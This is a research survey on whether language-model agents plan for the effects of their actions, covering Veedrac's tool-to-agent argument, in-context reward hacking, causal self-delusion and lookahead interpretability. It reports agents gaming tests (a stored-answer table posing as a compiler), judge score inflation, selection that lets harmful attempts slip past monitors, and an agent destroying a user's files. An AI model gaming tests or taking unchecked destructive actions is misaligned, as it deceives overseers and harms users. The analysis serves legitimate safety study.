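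The choice of training examples also matters. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict a program's terminal output before the program runs, and deliberately includes failed runs in the data. A model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where a warning would be most useful. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model the real outcomes of several possible moves in games such as Sokoban, including dead ends. It condenses these outcomes into short explanations of why one move was better than the others, and trains the model to produce them. Such data covers the consequences of actions not taken, which a planner needs to compare its options.

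In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to write a forecast before each action, giving the next steps, some keywords likely to appear, and its confidence of success. When they taught this format only in the later training stages, the forecasts were plausible but had little predictive value. They call this the format-capability gap, and it means that a written forecast is weak evidence of foresight. To address this, they added forecasts to the agent transcripts in an earlier, much larger training stage. Another language model wrote each forecast from what actually happened next.

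On seven sets of search questions, the full method averaged 50.6%, against 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.0% when forecasts appeared only in the later stages. A model that saw forecasts in the early stage but then learned to act without writing them scored 45.2%. That is only 0.9 points below ordinary training, but it suggests that early exposure to forecasts helps mainly when the model goes on to write them.

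The last stage rewards the forecasts themselves. For confidence $q$ and a final outcome $I$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

$$I - (q - I)^2$$

so a confidence of 80% earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. A further reward depends on whether the predicted keywords appear later in the attempt. This can happen because the forecast was accurate, or because the model wrote the forecast and then acted to fulfil it. The reward is the same in both cases, so this training could encourage a limited form of what Kulveit and colleagues predicted, in which a model acts to make its own predictions come true.

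## The view that consequences matter whatever the model plans

The two views described so far differ on what inside the network causes a command. On a third view, that question matters less, because a model that produces effective text is dangerous once software executes the text, even if nothing in the network aims at the effect. If a command deletes the only copy of a file, the file is gone whether the model was imitating a careless programmer or pursuing a goal. Similarly, the companies whose systems AI models entered during cybersecurity tests in 2026 (covered in a later section) had to deal with an intrusion in either case.

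### A model with no goals that writes an agent

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story about a text predictor that seems safe. It has no wants and no memory between runs, and one run can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short shell script that does the following:

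1. It asks the same model to list ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model, in a separate run, for code that implements it.
3. It executes that code immediately.

The model could give this answer without a hidden motive. It only has to represent that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas automatically is a good way to get paperclips.

The owner in the story reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed, because the model had to make up the name of the command for querying itself. It might have placed a lot of orders. Or one run might have produced code that passed information to later runs, and others might have added error handling and a shared database, until one group of programs was coordinated enough to shut down the rest. Veedrac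 writes that the system "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model".

A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, gives a shorter version of the argument. If someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they control, that plan will probably use the AI itself, because it is one of those resources and an unusually effective one.

### What the argument needs

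Veedrac's story combines three premises:

- **Effectiveness:** training has made the model's answers good, so it tends to give answers that would work.
- **Execution:** a person or a program carries out the answer.
- **Repetition:** the executed program calls the model again and builds on the results.

The argument doesn't need a model with goals, but its effectiveness premise requires one that represents more than text. Veedrac accepts that the model represented what the script would do and how that related to the text it had to produce. This is planning for text, where the property $u$ is that the text contains a method that would work, and judging whether a method would work takes some representation of the world.

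The premise about execution has changed the most since 2022. When a harness runs the model's code, a person can block it only if the developer has added an approval step.

The harness also runs the model repeatedly, so the model no longer has to invent a loop. Some harms take only a single command, such as one that sends a payment. But the ending of Veedrac's story depends on repetition, because the system there becomes far more capable than any single answer. Veedrac presents that ending as a possibility and offers no evidence that it would happen.

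In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, one commenter complained that the post presents an intuition as if it were an argument, and called the idea that agency is independent of optimisation power clearly false under any reasonable definitions. This is a fair criticism of the general thesis, but the three premises don't depend on that idea. They require only that a system can optimise for something that no part of it has as a goal, and experiments can test whether this happens.

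### The dispute over tools and agents

The argument grew out of a 2012 dispute in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, for neglecting a safer design, the tool. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. For Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool displays the action and the reasons for it, while the agent executes it. Programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution.

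Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could run as one. He also expected that people could inspect a tool's reasoning, and he saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* classed such a system as a "planning Oracle", a name that highlights how it searches for plans before it displays anything.

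In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If human checking takes a fraction $h$ of a task's time, speeding up everything else can make the whole task at most $1/h$ times faster. When checking takes half the time, for example, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. So the better the AI gets, the more its users gain by removing the human. Gwern also expected people to check less carefully as they got used to the AI, like drivers who follow their GPS without thinking.

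The other reason is that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to compute. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so if it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

Gwern adds that Google Maps is a doubtful example of a tool. Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and the company adjusts the product based on how people use it. This is close to Veedrac's later point, because the optimisation happens in this loop around the route-finder.

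The spread of agents by 2026 counts against Karnofsky's default picture. Chatbots without tools fit his description, but developers have also connected the same models to shells and browsers. He was right that calculation and execution can be separated, since removing an agent's harness leaves a system that only displays text. But a language model doesn't come with a readable list of options and their scores, so the inspection he hoped for is much harder. He had partly anticipated these problems by 2016, when he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools, and that deep learning made transparency extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

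Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly hand whole software projects to agents, which produce more code than anyone can review, so oversight comes to depend on automated tests. The prediction about intelligence is harder to judge. Training on executed attempts improves agents, as the previous section described, but the models behind these agents got much of their general ability from predicting fixed text, which is how Gwern expected people to train tools. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern says he was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after this kind of training alone.

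*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It also says that companies are building agents because customers want them. Veedrac's argument depends only on the point about customers.

### Optimisation through feedback, without retraining

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers first studied it in training, where high scores change the weights. In-context reward hacking happens while the weights stay fixed, as the model receives feedback on its output and tries again.

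*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) gave an early demonstration in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, as judged by simulated people, and the tweets also became more toxic. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, point out that the toxicity was a side effect, separate from the engagement being scored. They wanted to know whether the main score itself could become misleading.

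In their experiment, one copy of a model edited a college application essay and another copy graded it from 1 to 10 and gave advice. They ran five rounds on each of 23 essays, in four settings that varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. Three human annotators graded every version using the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the model judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. A judge that saw each essay without the conversation gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as judge. The gap was clear when editor and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a feedback loop can inflate a judge's scores without any training.

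A loop can also optimise by generating many candidates and keeping the best. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and an exploit always gets the top score, then the chance that a search over $n$ attempts ends with an exploit is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this is about 63%, although the model produces an exploit only once in a hundred attempts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, stresses that the selection procedure doesn't need to represent the flaw, because keeping high scores is enough. The scoring error does have to affect the ranking, so a scorer that adds the same amount to every score does no harm here.

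Such loops are useful when the scoring is sound. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, uses language models to generate new ones and scores them automatically. It has found new mathematical constructions this way.

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when the scoring is incomplete. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined those features. A search program ran the agents repeatedly and chose among their results, without retraining them. When the task was to build a C compiler, an agent wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The search program selected this table, which passed 97% of the visible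 tests and none of the hidden ones.

The search program only compared 97 with 53, so the preference for the fake compiler came from the loop. But the agent made the fake, by running the test programs through an existing compiler and saving the outputs. That is hard to explain unless the agent had some representation of what the tests check.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. That definition is too broad, because an agent that can't combine the features would also show a gap. Weaker models did have larger gaps. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the search method mattered less than the model's capability.

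Newer models are also vulnerable to bad feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced wrong tests into 184 programming problems by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests, then let each model revise its program over several turns. The success rates of all six models fell, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy a wrong test. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test seemed right. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it looks more like trusting false evidence than chasing a score, and the user gets a broken program in either case.

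### What inner planning still decides

The main objection is that what a model plans for still determines what kind of danger it poses. If a monitor blocks a harmful command, a model that aims only to give a good answer may just give a different one. A model that plans for the command's effect may look for a way around the monitor, pursue the same effect in new settings, and hide what it is doing. Veedrac partly concedes this, noting that the owner in the story easily left the script alone but shouldn't expect it to be so easy if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run.

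The experiments also show that a model's weights affect how often it reward hacks. Chen and colleagues put several versions of Qwen3 8B through the same loop with the same wrong tests. They counted 229 cases of reward hacking in the original model, 855 after reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and 85 when the training data included wrong feedback. Because the loop was identical, the tenfold difference between the two trained versions came from their weights. This doesn't show that the worst version was planning for anything, because a learned habit of trusting tests would produce the same result.

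Defenders of the view can reply that a loop may produce persistence, generalisation and concealment without any inner aim. If a harness returns each error message to the model and prompts it again, the attempts will continue. A stored prompt can carry a trick from one task to the next. Wahi describes an automatic prompt revision that raised a model judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, without changing precision at identifying defects. Selection can also produce concealment, because if developers discard every attempt that a monitor flags and keep the highest scorers, any harmful attempts that remain are ones the monitor missed.

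This reply shows that these behaviours do not prove inner planning. But when they come from the loop, developers can remove them by limiting the number of attempts, deleting the stored prompt or changing the scoring. If the model itself plans for the effect, the tendency stays in the weights and can reappear in another harness. To help tell these cases apart, developers can run the same model on the same task with a single attempt and no stored text. If the harmful behaviour disappears, the loop was probably necessary, and if it remains, the cause is more likely in the network or the prompt.

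Some precautions make sense before anyone knows whether a model plans for effects. Requiring approval for irreversible commands, for example, prevents damage whether a command comes from habit, imitation or a plan. But the approver often relies on the model's explanation of the command, and a model that plans for effects might write that explanation to get the command approved.

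## Why carrying out a predicted action differs from predicting it

A command is evidence of what the person who typed it knew. If an administrator deletes a file and the website keeps running, the administrator probably knew the file was unused. The same command isn't evidence of that knowledge if it came from a model that guessed. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model can miss this difference when it starts to act, even if it predicts recorded behaviour perfectly.

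### Observing an action and performing it

Suppose a server has two files, A and B. One is the live file, which the website depends on, and the other is an old copy. Each is equally likely to be the live one. An expert knows which is live and always deletes the old copy, but the transcripts don't show how the expert knows. Half the transcripts contain "delete A", half contain "delete B", and the website keeps working every time. Ortega and colleagues give an example with the same structure, using two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog.

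Let $\theta$ be the live file, $a$ the deletion and $o$ the result. A model that has learned the transcripts perfectly gives each deletion a probability of one half. After "delete A", it computes the chance of success as

$$P(o = \text{success} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{success} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

because the expert deletes A only when B is live. As a prediction about the expert, this is correct.

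When the harness samples the command from the model, the choice no longer depends on which file is live. Causal notation marks this by writing $do(a)$ for an action that someone performs without regard to its usual causes. The action then gives no information about $\theta$, so $P(\theta \mid a)$ becomes $P(\theta)$:

$$P(o = \text{success} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{success} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

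In 1,000 runs, the model deletes A about 500 times, and the website survives about 250 of those deletions. But each time, after issuing the command, the model predicts that success is certain. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. More transcripts or a larger network would not remove it, because "delete A" is followed by success in every transcript.

The problem disappears if the text contains what the expert knew. If a configuration file in the context shows which file is live, the model can choose correctly, and $P(o \mid \theta, a)$ and $P(o \mid \theta, do(a))$ are equal.

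### How the error survives new evidence

Feedback after the action can correct the mistake, but a model that counts its own action as evidence will correct it too slowly. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

and they differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$. Suppose the expert deletes the right file 95% of the time. The model deletes A, and a health check that is right 90% of the time reports that the website is down. The correct probability that A was the unused file is now 10%. With the extra factor it is 68%, so the model would probably continue as if the health check were wrong. If the check were never wrong, both calculations would give zero. The damage therefore depends on how much the observations reveal, and an `exit code 0` after a deletion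 reveals nothing about which file was live.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. An expert who knew the best one chose it 60% of the time. The researchers calculated exactly how an imitator without that knowledge would play under each rule, and printed three runs of 20 rounds for each. When the imitator counted its past choices as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a poor machine. In one, it played the same poor machine 19 times, although it won only 5 of the 20 rounds. When it did not count its past choices as evidence, all three runs settled on the best machine.

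The same can happen within plain text, because the model conditions on each token it generates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell". People who write an author's name usually know it, so after this guess the model is more likely to generate text that treats Maxwell as the author.

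The simple example excludes one way a good predictor can correct its forecast. If the text shows that an AI agent is typing the commands, and the training data includes transcripts of agents that guessed, the model can learn that such agents succeed only half the time, but it still won't know which file is live.

### What on-policy training repairs

In a hand-built probabilistic model, a programmer can leave out $P(a \mid \theta)$ for actions the model chose. A transformer has no separate factor to remove, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model samples an action, and the environment responds to it. An expert who knows $\theta$ then reveals the action they would have taken, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Because the model's own choices stay in the history and were unrelated to $\theta$, the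 network learns not to infer $\theta$ from them. It learns to predict observations in the usual way.

This requires an expert for every attempt. Recordings can't replace the expert, because if the model chooses "delete A" where the recording has "delete B", the rest of the recording no longer applies. A recording that starts with "delete A" doesn't help either, because a different file was live when it was made. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

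On-policy training can use the results of the model's own attempts in place of the expert. In this data, the model's choice doesn't depend on $\theta$, so "delete A" leads to success half the time and $P(o \mid a)$ equals $P(o \mid do(a))$. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed. A small transformer learned from recordings of experts who knew the whole code, then trained further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. A measure of the gap between its predicted and true chances of opening the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training could not supply the positions of the five switches that changed.

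Agent training usually doesn't score observations, so it doesn't directly correct the forecast. It adjusts only the choice of command. Both deletions have the same pass rate, so $p_i(r_i - J)$ in the earlier formula is zero for each, and training doesn't favour either one.

Training with a reward can teach the model to check which file is in use before deleting one. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of running a command that shows which file is in use and then deleting the other. This always succeeds, so the overall pass rate is 0.505 and the gradient on that choice is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.505) \approx 0.005$. Because the gradient is positive, repeated updates make checking more common. Imitating the expert would not have this effect, because the expert never had to check. But the reward can't reinforce checking if the model never does it during training.

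Douglas and colleagues also found a problem with how a predictor accounts for its own later actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. A model that learns from these players and is asked for a winning game therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more. It usually avoids the better plan because the players in its data usually failed to complete it.

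Training the model repeatedly on its own wins raises the chance of a first diamond to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in finite tasks if every action starts with some chance of being chosen. Their experiments used only toy games, so they don't show how much of either problem remains in a trained language model.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

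A model can also infer the writer's skill from its own output. In ordinary text, a writer who has made several arithmetic errors will probably make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models follow this pattern. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needed no planning, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had made at least one error in more than half its runs.

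To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the measure excluded errors carried forward from earlier turns. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in these large models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

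Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not made less accurate by earlier errors in the context, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had made them less inclined to continue the pattern in the context. Another is that the harness removed their earlier reasoning, and they worked out each new answer without referring to the old ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't write out their reasoning, which shows that the errors have to be in the context to do harm.

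*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models on different tasks. When the context contained earlier mistakes, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. Gemini reasoned before answering, so reasoning does not fully fix the problem. In smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers did not fix it either, but adding artificial mistakes to the training conversations improved results by 43–60% over ordinary training. Ordinary training may seldom have put the models in conversations that already contained mistakes, which would explain both results.

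Simple copying may explain some of these results. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely small models were to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect remained when the result didn't mention failure, so most of it came from the call's text being in the context. This looks like copying, with no inference about the writer's skill or the state of the world. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, but Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that errors also persisted in Qwen3-8B without reasoning. When Serval added 10 to a counter in the model's own earlier output, the error continued in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true value before each message corrected it within two steps. It is unclear from Serval's results whether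 a single reminder would be enough, and the effect of scope reminders on Claude Mythos 5 faded, as a later section describes.

Errors also cluster in real agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Some of this must come from hard tasks, where a model would make several mistakes anyway, so the ratio doesn't measure self-conditioning. Software agents often recovered because test results and error messages exposed their mistakes, while computer-use agents with less helpful feedback stayed stuck. Ortega and colleagues' analysis would predict this, since informative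 observations leave less room for delusion.

Agents often recover from errors in some settings. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that, in 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

### When the record doesn't match the world

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, destroyed a user's files after a command failed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out the agent, had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent ran `mkdir`, which failed, and then moved the files as if the new folder existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, probably because a Windows move command can rename a file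 when the destination folder is missing, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before.

Readers discussing anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* quoted the agent's apology, which described the move commands as ones "which I misinterpreted as successful". The apology also said the files were in an unknown location, which doesn't match the database's account. It was the agent's guess, made afterwards, about what caused the error.

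Self-delusion is one possible explanation. People rarely type `mv` after seeing `mkdir` fail, so in a recorded session each `mv` is evidence that the folder exists. An `mv` that an agent produces without checking is no such evidence, but a model that treats it like a person's command will assign a higher probability to the folder's existence after every move. The agent may instead have misread the result of `mkdir`. In either case, listing the directory before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing.

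Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such mismatches in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped an agent just after it changed a database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They then varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the agent's history contained a success or failure message, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with both models combined.

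| Message in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Trusting a success message is usually reasonable, so these figures show the harm done by a false record, not that the agent is mistaken about its own actions. Another experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues comes closer to showing such a mistake. An agent had stored a wrong value, and they put the correct value into its history in two ways while leaving the wrong one in the world. When they added a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% when the note was empty. When they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value itself, the share fell from 50% to 44%. A model that was merely copying useful information should have improved with both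 edits. The result fits a model that treats its own recorded action as proof that the work is done, although the edits also differed in who seemed to be speaking and in whether the wrong value remained visible.

Such mismatches also arise without any editing. Of 1,074 runs where agents had declared the task finished, 393 ended with a wrong value that a success message had confirmed as stored. Agents can check the stored state but often don't. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with out-of-date experience of a task read back the stored data after their first change in 30% of runs and succeeded in 46%. When a hand-written history included such a check, agents copied the check in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%.

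### What each view has to accept

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still not act as well as the expert, because it can reproduce the expert's confidence without having the expert's information. People who see an agent as a text predictor have to accept this. They are right that connecting a tool leaves the network's computation unchanged, but in the two-file case that is why the model errs. It still outputs "success is certain" when it deletes a file itself, although this is true only of the expert's deletion.

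The result makes the definition of planning for effects stricter for those who think outcome training produces it. A planner has to calculate an action's expected value with $do(a)$, because one that used $P(o \mid a)$ would delete A with complete confidence. On-policy training provides the right kind of data, but only for situations the model encounters and actions it tries. The results of Nam and colleagues suggest that a model can train on outcomes and still handle its own mistakes badly, so evidence of such training is not enough to show that a model can predict the effects of its own actions.

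The two-file case clearly illustrates the view that consequences matter whatever the model plans. But Veedrac's argument assumes that training has made the model's answers effective, and an answer can look effective merely because it worked for people who knew more. The case also affects the precaution of requiring approval for irreversible commands. A model that has proposed deleting A may explain that B is the live file, without planning to mislead anyone, because an expert's command to delete A would imply that. The approver therefore needs to check the server as well as read the explanation.

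## How language models look ahead when writing text

Planning for text and planning for effects both require lookahead, meaning internal computation about something later than the next token. Most of the evidence for lookahead in language models comes from rhymes, short answers and small programs that are never run.

### Preparing for later tokens

Pretraining scores each prediction on the next token alone, so it may seem to give a network no reason to look further. But in a transformer, the computation at later positions can read activations from earlier ones. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, the full gradient is

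$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the network for computing something at position $i$ that helps it predict a later token. The later text is fixed during pretraining, so these terms don't reward the network for steering it.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something for use at later tokens that doesn't help with the present one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever helps most with the present token also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, leaving out the gradient terms through which the loss at a later position affects computation at an earlier one. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but it is never trained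 to store anything there for later use. If it performs as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

The first experiment used an artificial task. The model received a series of numbers $x$ and sometimes had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten. An ordinary two-layer model learned to compute each sine when the number arrived, although it didn't need it for the current output. When the sum was required at 10% of positions, the ordinary model's normalised error was 0.016, compared with 0.97 for the myopic model. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

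Predicting ordinary text required much less looking ahead. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the loss was 3.28 after normal training, 3.40 after myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could read only the current token. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. The gap between normal and myopic training widened with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

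How far ahead a model's computation carries information about its output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation before an output reveals about later tokens. The amount fell steadily for more distant tokens in text from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in a long path-finding task.

Pre-caching alone is not planning. A writer with a plan chooses earlier words to suit the ending, but the stored sines did not affect the outputs until the model used them.

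### The rhyme experiment

The best-known evidence for this kind of preparation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model wrote most of this line without a target and looked for a rhyme at the last word. The model could also have picked the rhyme first and written the line to end on it.

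Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to an output, then checked the explanation by changing those features in the original model. For the couplet, they found the following:

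1. The end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with "it".
2. At the newline, before the second line begins, these activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Partway through the line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a rabbit. They could also make the line end in "green" by inserting features for that word taken from another poem. The same change had no effect at any other position.

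In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the rest of the line prepared for the new word. Some lines did, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but "who tried to be helpful and green" looks more like a line with a word stuck on the end. The change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" is stronger evidence of preparation, but it is a single example.

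Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tracing method misses some plans. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme experiment into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept $t$ that does two things:

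- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce $t$ at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to produce a context that suits $t$.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" and already represents Austin when it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the example shows forward planning. It probably doesn't show backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

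*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker definition of planning, in which a model plans a paragraph if its activations contain decodable information about the paragraph before the model writes it. The researchers took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next one. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an empty prompt and let it write. The results resembled the true paragraph about as closely as text generated from the true paragraph's first five tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, reconstructions barely resembled the next topic before the paragraph break (an average similarity of 0.12) but resembled it more closely at the break (0.48). When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole text, they recovered the general subject but few details.

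Information that can be decoded from a model's activations may play no role in producing its text. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, its later outputs are predictable whether or not it plans them. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time. A plan could still have been stored at other positions, which weren't changed, but the probe's success wasn't evidence that the model used the information the probe detected.

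### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one. "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally ends with "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Another task used arithmetic problems. For example, if there are five dogs and four leave, the model has to write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1".

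The researchers traced the computation with transcoders. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder is an extra network trained to reproduce one MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used these features to build a circuit, a graph in which each link shows how much one feature directly increases another's activation. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description of the job activates features for "accountant", which activate features that make "an" more likely.

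| Qwen-3 parameters | Writes "an" where it is correct | Writes "is" where it is correct | "Accountant"-type features in the "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Fails | Seldom active |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly below chance | Far more active in successes than in failures |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Far more active in successes than in failures |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always | Active in both |

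The small models' failures with "is" were not failures of arithmetic. They got the number right and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Changing the features showed that they affect the model's output. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. These changes had little effect where the answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the model's default.

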